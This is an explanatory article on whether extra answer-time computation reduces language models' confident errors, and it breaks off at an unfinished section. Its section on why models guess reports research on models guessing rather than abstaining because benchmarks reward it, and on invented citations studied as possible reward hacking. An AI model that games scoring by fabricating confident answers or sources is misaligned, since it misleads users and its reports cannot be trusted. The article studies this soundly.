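# Does Extra Computation at Answer Time Reduce an AI System's Confident Errors Outside Its Competence?

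## Confident errors, the competence boundary and the price of checking

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers to questions. Every model gets some questions that it cannot answer correctly. It sometimes declines to answer them, but it often gives a wrong answer worded as confidently as its right ones, and a reader who cannot check the answer cannot tell that it is wrong. Developers try to reduce these errors during training, and they can also try when a question arrives by using more inference-time compute, which is the computation a trained model uses to answer. They can run the model longer or more than once, test whether the question suits the model, or have a second system judge the answer. Any of these methods can also suppress right answers, so whether the extra compute is worthwhile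 depends on how often the model would otherwise be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer does.

### The competence boundary

The competence boundary separates inputs that a system can answer correctly from those it cannot because it lacks the knowledge, the ability or the necessary information. Much of the literature uses the narrower term "knowledge boundary", and researchers draw it in different places. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside if the model answers correctly under at least one wording of the question. This standard is generous because a user normally tries only one wording. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a boundary that separates stable, correct answers from guesses and shifts with the task, the subject and the prompt. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language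 Models* (2024), distinguishes whether people know a fact at all, whether the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contain it, and whether tests have shown that the model can produce it. Extra computation might bring out a fact that a first attempt missed if the parameters contain it, but it can help much less if they do not.

A question can fall outside the boundary for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

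A model may make a confident error because it never learned the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all in the wrong season. No pattern links a name to a birthday, so a model cannot work out a date that was missing from its training data.

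The problem may be too hard for the model. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. The question contains all the information needed to answer it, but language models process text in tokens (word pieces), which makes counting letters awkward. More computation can move the competence boundary in such cases, because a model may solve a problem at a high reasoning budget (the number of tokens it may spend, or the effort level it runs at, before it answers) that it can't solve at a low one.

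A question may lack information that anyone would need to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline to answer when they should, gives the example of a dog owner with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram who asks how much to give but does not mention the dog's weight. Reasoning cannot supply the weight. The benchmark treats declining as the right response in six situations: missing details, unclear intentions, false premises, matters of personal viewpoint, questions to which nobody knows the answer, and events after the model's training. *I-CALM* (2026) separates questions that nobody could answer as asked from questions with a checkable answer that the model does not know. The distinction matters because declining a factual question may lose an answer that would have been right, while declining to state the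 dog's dose loses nothing.

Finally, the input may be unlike the training data, as when a system trained on adult patients' records is given a newborn's. Safeguards may also fail in this case, because a confidence score that was reliable on familiar inputs may not be on unfamiliar ones.

### Confident errors and abstentions

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. These are confident errors, meaning wrong answers that a system gives as definite or with a confidence score high enough to pass its rule for answering. Most researchers call them "hallucinations", but some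 also use that word for statements that the model's sources don't support, even if the statements are true.

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues include "I don't know", a request for the missing detail, a statement of uncertainty, and a reply that answers only the answerable part of a question. They exclude refusals on safety or policy grounds, which don't depend on what the model knows. A hedged guess ("I would guess 1912") falls between a definite answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues concede that the usual sorting of replies into right, wrong and abstained handles hedges badly.

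### Extra passes, boundary checks and auxiliary verifiers

An extra pass is another run of a model on the same question, or a longer run that produces more reasoning. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, describe a parallel form, in which the model produces several independent answers that are then combined, and a sequential form, in which one line of reasoning continues for longer. Parallel passes help if wrong answers vary from run to run and right ones do not. Longer reasoning helps if the model can find its own mistakes, but it may also lead the model to answer a question it would otherwise have declined. Zhao and colleagues derive a formal limit on what longer reasoning can add. The compute multiple of a method is the compute it uses divided by the compute used for one ordinary answer from the same model.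 For example, three answers of ordinary length have a compute multiple of three.

A boundary check tests whether a question is within the model's competence before the system releases an answer. It does not judge the answer itself. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built one from a model's internal activity. Before a model writes its first token, it scores every token that could come first. They took the highest score among tokens that open an answer, subtracted the highest score among tokens that open an "I don't know", and called the difference the commit-abstain margin. Across ten small models, an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that reads the parts of the network that produce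 the margin made the choice between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more accurate. Such a check takes very little computation because it needs no finished answer. However, the unanswerable questions in the study were either open questions without a definite answer or questions about texts with the relevant part missing, so the result does not establish that the same signal would flag a question about an obscure person's birthday.

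An auxiliary verifier is a separate model or program that judges a proposed answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a "Licensing Oracle" that compares each factual claim with a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails the check. Ackermann and Emanuilov report that it let no false answer through. This result depends on the store, and the system gives no answer to questions the store doesn't cover. A verifier that is itself a language model can judge more kinds of answer, but it has its own competence boundary. With either kind of verifier, the system uses computation to produce the answer and then more to check it.

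### Three ways to count errors

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions at a low reasoning budget and then at a high one, with these invented results.

| | Low budget | High budget |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 25 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 25 |
| Answer rate (answers ÷ all questions) | 60% | 75% |
| Wrong-answer share (wrong ÷ all questions) | 20% | 25% |
| Error rate when answering (wrong ÷ answers) | 33% | 33% |
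| Guess rate (wrong ÷ wrong plus abstentions) | 33% | 50% |

The higher budget turned 15 abstentions into ten right answers and five wrong ones, so the model got worse as measured by the wrong-answer share. The error rate when answering didn't change, because two-thirds of the new answers were right, the same proportion as before. The guess rate, which measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't answer correctly, rose by half.

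All three figures are correct, but each can mislead on its own. The wrong-answer share, which Zhao and colleagues report as the "hallucination ratio", counts the errors that reach users, but it rises whenever a model answers more questions with less than perfect accuracy. The error rate when answering can fall close to zero if a model answers almost nothing. The guess rate can rise even when there are no new errors. If the higher budget had turned 20 abstentions into 20 right answers and added no errors, the guess rate would still have gone from 33% to 50%, because the abstentions left its denominator and the 20 errors stayed. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) therefore does not treat a lower answer rate as a failure without also considering the error rate, and a higher answer rate calls for the same caution.

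When a set contains only unanswerable questions, every definite answer is wrong. The error rate when answering is therefore always 100%, and the wrong-answer share equals the guess rate.

### When to answer

Which budget in the table is better depends on the harm that a wrong answer does. Let a right answer earn 1 unit, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost a penalty of L units. If the chance of being right is p, an answer brings on average

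p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranged, the condition is

p > L / (1 + L).

With L = 1, the system should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 80% with L = 4 and about 95% with L = 20. *Is That Your Final Answer?* (Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme, 2025) uses penalties of 0, 1 and 20, which it calls Exam, Jeopardy and High-Stakes odds. No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues observe that overstating the load an elevator can carry does more harm than inventing an acronym or making a small mistake when helping a student study.

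By this rule, the 15 extra answers, two thirds of which were right, were worth giving if L / (1 + L) is below two thirds, which means L below 2. At L = 1 they raise the score from 20 to 25. At L = 4 they lower it from −40 to −50, although the answers are no less reliable than before. At L = 4 the model would score higher at either budget by giving no answers at all.

The rule depends on p, and a model that overestimates its chance of being right will lose points even when it applies the rule. Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of the time (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) how each answer would be scored. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than a program that always answered "I don't know" would have done.

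### When a check pays

Suppose that L = 4 and that a check catches 70% of errors but wrongly blocks 5% of correct answers. Of 1,000 questions, 200 lie outside the system's competence. It answers all of these incorrectly and the other 800 correctly, so without the check it scores 800 − 4 × 200 = 0. The check turns 140 wrong answers into abstentions, which saves 560 units, and blocks 40 correct answers, which loses 40. The net gain is 520 units.

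If only 10 of the 1,000 questions lie outside the system's competence, the check catches 7 errors and saves 28 units. It also blocks 5% of the 990 right answers, which loses 49.5 units on average. The system ends up 21.5 units worse off, even before counting the computation the check uses, because there are too few errors to offset the lost right answers. The check still reduces the error rate among the questions the system answers from 1% to about 0.3%, as its makers promised.

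In general, if a share q of questions lies outside competence, and the check catches a share c of the errors, blocks a share b of the right answers and costs k units per question to run, the gain per question is

q × c × L − (1 − q) × b − k.

For a free check with the figures above, the break-even point is q = 1.75%. An operator therefore needs to know roughly how often users ask questions the system cannot answer before judging how good a check is. A check that performs very well on a test set where the system cannot answer half the questions may lose money on ordinary traffic.

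The check also needs to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. In the case with 200 outside questions, it blocked 180 answers. Had the system blocked 180 answers at random, it would have removed on average 36 wrong ones and 144 right ones, saving 144 units on the wrong answers and losing 144 on the right ones. The wrong-answer share would have dropped from 20% to 16.4%, but the error rate when answering would have stayed at 20% and the score at zero.

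Suppose a right answer is worth ten cents to the operator and the check adds three cents per question. Then k is 0.3, checking 1,000 questions costs 300 units, and the gain of 520 shrinks to 220. At six cents per question, the check loses money. Three cents is a realistic order of magnitude. Kalai and colleagues spent US$2,778.56 putting the SimpleQA questions to four models under five scoring conditions, or roughly three cents for each set of two answers and a judgement. Published scores seldom include the cost of checking, and Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves it out.

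### Why models guess

If abstaining is so often the better choice, we need to explain why models do it so little. The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote it. One part covers the first stage of training, and the other covers what follows.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and so assigns a probability to any sentence. Read a high probability as "valid" and a low one as "error", and every language model doubles as a classifier of valid and invalid statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that the two jobs are linked:

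share of generated statements that are wrong ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V| / |E| − δ.

The classifier's error rate is measured on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the data, which pretraining tends to make small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V| / |E| is small as well. Where the data contain no pattern, the classifier can do little better than guess, so its error rate approaches one half and the bound approaches 100%. A companion theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data are free of errors and contain many examples of "I don't know". Models rarely make mistakes about national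 capitals, which the data repeat many times.

Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the tests developers use to compare models encourage guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so L and the bar for answering are both 0. Abstaining always scores 0, while some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice, just as in an exam without negative marking. Of ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even its guidelines may score "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

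Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini nearly stopped abstaining and overtook it, with 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Per 100 questions, it abstained about 62 fewer times and gave about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones. By the rule for answering, this change is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the credit for a right one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the questions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it is not.

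Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the whole account, but the evidence is against the strong form of their claim. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always produce some continuation and has no internal representation of what it does and does not know. Rewards could then change the style of its guesses but not the need to guess, and only an external verifier could help. Yet GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA and was right far more often on the questions it answered when free to abstain than on those it answered only when instructed to. Nguyen and colleagues also found a usable signal that a question was unanswerable before the first word of the answer. The objection holds only in that the signal is imperfect, which Kalai and colleagues do not deny. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that accuracy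 will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

Whether rewards caused the guessing is harder to establish. In a preregistered study, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about court cases and scientific literature to twelve openly available versions of models at successive stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the models with later training but not in the original ones. But the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted that inventing a source would be most tempting, and simple obedience to the request could explain the rest. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require an experiment that changes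 the reward during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports such an experiment, though not on citations. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes it more plausible that rewards cause guessing, but it doesn't show that the rewards used in commercial training did so.

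## Comparing several answers to the same question

A model that guesses may give a different answer when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, so comparing several answers is a natural way to decide whether to trust one of them. Researchers tried this on image classifiers before language models.

### Averaging several networks

An image classifier gives a probability to every label on a fixed list, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. It does this even for an image that fits none of the labels. A deep ensemble is a group of classifiers, usually of the same design, that developers train separately on the same images. Each network starts from different random parameters and sees the images in a different order, so the networks make somewhat different errors. When a new image arrives, each of the M networks processes it and the system averages their probabilities:

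p(label) = [p₁(label) + p₂(label) + … + p_M(label)] / M.

Suppose one network gives a blurred picture a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog, while another gives the reverse. Either network alone would answer confidently. Their average is 50% for each label, so a system that answers only above 80% would abstain. Using M networks takes M times the compute of using one, and training compute and storage grow by the same factor.

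Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles of ten networks with six other ways of estimating confidence. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They tested the classifiers on images degraded by 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. One of their measures was calibration error, which they computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averaging the gaps. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and 70% right answers has a gap of 0.20.

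| Calibration error on distorted images | Compute multiple | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network, confidence rescaled | about 1 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ten networks | 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The middle row shows temperature scaling, an alternative that needs little computation and adjusts all confidence scores by a factor fitted on familiar images. On CIFAR-10 it achieved most of the ensemble's improvement at the median, but it did much worse than the ensemble on the harder distortions. The ensembles were also the most accurate method on distorted images, so they improved the answers as well as lowering confidence.

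Ensembles did not eliminate confident errors on wholly unfamiliar inputs. In one test, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. The advantage also did not extend to every kind of data. When the researchers scrambled some of the information in a dataset of advertising clicks, the median calibration error was 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.097 for a single network, although the ensemble's predictions were better on other measures.

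### One larger network

An ensemble has more parameters than any of its members, and a single network with more parameters might do just as well. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

ensemble uncertainty = average uncertainty of the members + disagreement between them.

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. In the cat and dog example, each network has an uncertainty of 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and the ensemble has 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50. The difference of 0.32 comes from the networks' disagreement.

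Abe and colleagues found that disagreement between the networks in an ensemble added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond the networks' individual uncertainty. Ensembles disagreed more on unfamiliar images overall, but the difference almost vanished among images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. When the researchers matched an ensemble of four networks with one wider network, the two performed almost identically and tended to improve on the same images.

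In an earlier study, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of a single network and found no improvement on moderately or heavily distorted images. Both findings can be true, because Abe and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy, and doubling the width did not make the earlier network more accurate. Using a single network that matches an ensemble also saves little computation in many cases, because the two often have a similar number of parameters.

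Later work has confirmed that ensembles help with images but cast doubt on whether they help as much with other kinds of data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, a deep ensemble and two methods that imitate an ensemble with less computation. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 images, where the single network was right 56% of the time, the deep ensemble was again the most accurate and best calibrated. But *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found almost no benefit for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of items and the links between them. In computer vision, ensembles typically give the right label about 20% more probability than a single network does. On graphs the gain was below 1%, and it was no larger on unfamiliar data or with ten networks instead of five.

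Training several large language models just to compare them would be extremely expensive, and *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that even adapting and running several large pretrained models can cost too much. Sampling one language model repeatedly is much cheaper. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same model can produce different answers without further training, though all of them come from the same parameters.

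### Semantic entropy

A method that compared answers as strings would count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement, even though they mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compared meanings instead in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one.

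The method has five steps.

1. The model answers once at a low temperature, a setting that makes it pick its most likely tokens nearly every time. This is the answer whose correctness is in question.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times at a higher temperature, which lets the answers vary.
3. A language model tests whether one answer entails another, meaning that if the first is true the second must be true as well. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other.
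4. The system estimates the probability p of each group and computes the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where the sum runs over the groups.
5. The system abstains if the entropy is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The simplest version of the method uses the share of answers in each group as its probability, which gives

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

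Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are right or wrong. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold its answer when all ten meanings differ and release it when they are all the same. Another version weights each group of same-meaning answers by the probabilities the model gave to those answers, and it performed about equally well.

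Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct families, on five question sets. These covered trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), the life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school mathematics (SVAMP). The researchers removed the reference passages that accompany some questions, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

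They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The results below are averages over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its own answer is true, after showing it its other attempts | 0.698 |
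| Entropy over wordings, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, which is an advantage when users ask about subjects the developers did not anticipate.

The grouping step can cause mistakes. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The test put these answers into separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so the system flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

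The method also works on longer texts but takes more computation. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people with little coverage online, and split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were wrong. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim would answer and then answered each question three more times, for a total of 18 extra answers per claim. Semantic entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

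For a single question, the main procedure has a compute multiple of about 11, because it needs ten samples besides the original answer. The entailment tests add further computation. If the system compares each new answer with one member of each existing group, ten answers require from 9 comparisons, when all have the same meaning, to 45, when all differ. Each comparison can take two calls to the language model, one in each direction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions probes that approximate semantic entropy with less compute because they avoid the repeated sampling.

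An AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance but considerably weaker than the check in the earlier example, which caught 70% of errors while blocking 5% of right answers. If the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 means that a threshold blocking 5% of right answers catches about 31% of errors. Suppose, as before, that a system gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong and L is 4. The check then stops about 61 errors and 40 right answers, for a net gain of 206 units before computing costs. The error rate among the remaining answers falls from 20% to about 15.5%, so the system does abstain more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a right answer is worth ten cents, the gain is about two cents per question, and ten extra answers would have to cost less than that in total, or about a fifth of a cent each. Real entropy scores don't follow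 bell curves this closely, so these figures show only the order of magnitude.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy works only if a model gives conflicting answers when it does not know the right one. This is plausible for a birthday the model never learned, but less so for a common misconception, which the training data may repeat many times. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address answers that are consistently wrong because of errors in the training data or systematic failures of reasoning.

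Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. For four models on trivia and science questions, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 when they were self-consistent. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since errors selected for agreement are bound to have low entropy. The scores can fall below 0.5 because some right answers vary more than the repeated wrong ones.

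Other signals also weakened on self-consistent errors, although the definition of these errors does not guarantee this. The average probability of the answer's tokens distinguished them from right answers little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activity did better but were still less accurate than on varying errors.

How much this matters depends on how many errors repeat, and published figures range widely because they count different things. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. Even a system that abstained at the slightest disagreement would give those wrong answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at confident errors by models that had gone through later training, and found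 that in 68.4% of cases the model gave the same invented answer across ten samples. Confident errors are the most likely to repeat, so this figure doesn't conflict with the 12%. The samples were also drawn at a temperature of 0.7, which allows less variation than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

The same work reports that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on models without instruction training to 0.51 on models with it. This training may well make a model's answers more uniform, but it cannot fully explain the drop, because Farquhar and colleagues obtained 0.79 with models that had also been trained to follow instructions. The choice of questions and the sampling settings probably matter too.

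Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the total. If this trend continues, resampling a model will catch a smaller fraction of its errors as the model improves, though each check will require as many extra passes as before.

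A model can repeat an error even on a question within its competence. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, for instance after a message from a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the cases the model now got wrong. Across three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy, between 10% and 40% of these errors scored above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

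The confident errors recurred across settings more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-trained Mistral model on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the confident errors in the child setting overlapped with those in a second setting by 36%, against 8% for randomly chosen errors. Simhi and colleagues also tested three ways of using uncertainty to block errors, and the one that measured diversity among sampled answers let the most errors through. All of these errors fall within the model's competence by the generous standard that counts a fact as known if the model gets it right under at least one wording. They show that a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model is consistently wrong about things it never learned.

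Sampling can still expose many errors of this kind. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined nine Qwen and Llama models at the point in an answer where they settled on one option. In 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, the model had given the correct option a probability of at least 20%. If every new sample had a 20% chance of choosing the correct option, ten samples would include it at least once about 89% of the time, revealing a disagreement. Resampling cannot expose errors where the model gives nearly all the probability to one wrong answer.

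### Comparing different models

Another model may not repeat the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore reveal many errors that sampling either model alone would miss.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, first tested whether a better formula could predict a model's errors more accurately from its own answers. They sampled several answers to each question and scored how far each answer entailed each of the others. To estimate the best result any formula could achieve with these scores, they trained a neural network to predict errors from the full table. The best existing formulas already came close to that estimate. The estimate rose when they added scores comparing the model's answers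 with those of a second model, sometimes even when the second model was weaker.

To limit computation, Xue and colleagues proposed sampling the second model only when the first model's answers disagree moderately. If the first model's answers agree closely, the system releases its answer. If they disagree widely, it treats the answer as an error. With ten samples from each model and a third of questions reaching the second stage, the system would average about 13 samples per question instead of 20. However, the rule releases errors that the first model repeats across its samples, because close agreement keeps those answers from reaching the second model.

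Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the comparison between models is most useful where this rule would skip it. They used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and calculated two quantities from the similarity in meaning between answers:

own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among one model's answers

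total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between that model's answers and those of the other models.

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the disagreement among its own answers is 0. If other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the total uncertainty is 0.7 and the system can abstain. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a single model, wrong answers still differed more from other models' answers than right ones did. This gap narrowed as the disagreement within a model increased.

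Both conditions used ten answers per question, which makes the comparison a fair test of how to use extra passes. One condition took all ten from a single model, and the other took two from each of five models. On average, total uncertainty had a higher AUROC on every question set. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The low starting values suggest that resampling alone did little to identify either model's errors on these questions.

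Hamidieh and colleagues also compared the two conditions at a fixed answer rate, with the system answering the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the error rate when answering, averaged over the five smaller models.

| Question set | Ten answers from one model | Two answers from each of five models |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 33.8% | 30.8% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 31.0% | 29.8% |
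| NQ-Open (search queries) | 42.8% | 42.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.0% | 27.0% |

On HotpotQA, spreading the samples across five models produced about 2.4 fewer wrong answers and 2.4 more right ones per 100 questions. On the other datasets, the change was small or for the worse. A measure that combines all possible answer rates favoured the five models on every dataset, so the two reversals depend partly on where the operator sets the threshold. Almost a third of the answers given on HotpotQA were still wrong after the system withheld the most doubtful fifth.

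Disagreement between models is a good signal when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, because correct answers will match and wrong ones tend to differ. In summarisation, good summaries can differ a great deal, so high disagreement is little evidence that any of them is wrong. Disagreement can also count against a correct answer when only one model gives it. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some confident errors common to GPT-4.1 and Claude models. A second model can also serve as an additional check on an answer.

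### How many answers are enough

In image recognition, the benefits of extra networks level off quickly. Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the improvement. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who introduced deep ensembles in 2017, similarly found that five networks were significantly better than one and that going beyond ten added little.

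There is no equally clear figure for language models. Farquhar and colleagues settled on ten samples after testing different numbers, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that their AUROC rose with more samples. A small sample makes a model look more consistent than it is because it often misses the rarer answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues confirmed that the counting version of semantic entropy is too low for this reason in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). They proposed a correction that estimates how many distinct meanings the model would produce if sampling continued.

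If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, three samples will all agree on it 73% of the time, and ten samples will 35% of the time, so going from three to ten exposes many more errors. If the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it 90% of the time, and 100 samples still will 37% of the time. When an error is that stable, sampling a few answers from a different model is likely to be a better use of computation than sampling another 90 from the same one.

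## Longer reasoning with a confidence threshold in competition mathematics

A system can also use extra computation for one longer attempt instead of several separate answers. Jurayj and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that this helps distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They varied how long two models reasoned about competition mathematics problems, and accepted an answer only if the model gave it a high enough probability.

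### How the experiment worked

Jurayj and colleagues tested two models, DeepSeek R1-32B and s1-32B, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for secondary school students. Both models have 32 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so a random guess has about a one in a thousand chance of being right.

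A reasoning model normally ends its reasoning with a special marker and then gives its answer. To fix the reasoning length at, for example, 4,000 tokens, the researchers replaced any earlier marker with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. At 4,000 tokens they inserted the marker themselves, and the model had to answer from what it had worked out so far. They did this for every budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100.

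They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the log-probability of the whole answer, which converts back to an ordinary probability. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, then

confidence = exp(ln 0.98 + ln 0.99 + ln 0.97) = 0.94.

The system answers if its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Jurayj and colleagues used thresholds of 0, 0.5 and 0.95. In this example, the system would answer at the first two and abstain at the third.

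This confidence measures how firmly the reasoning so far points to the answer, not the probability that the answer is right. A model interrupted mid-calculation will probably spread its probability over several numbers, while a model that has just written a conclusion will usually repeat it with near certainty, even if it is wrong. At short budgets, the threshold may therefore detect unfinished reasoning more than doubtful answers.

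### More answers and more confident errors

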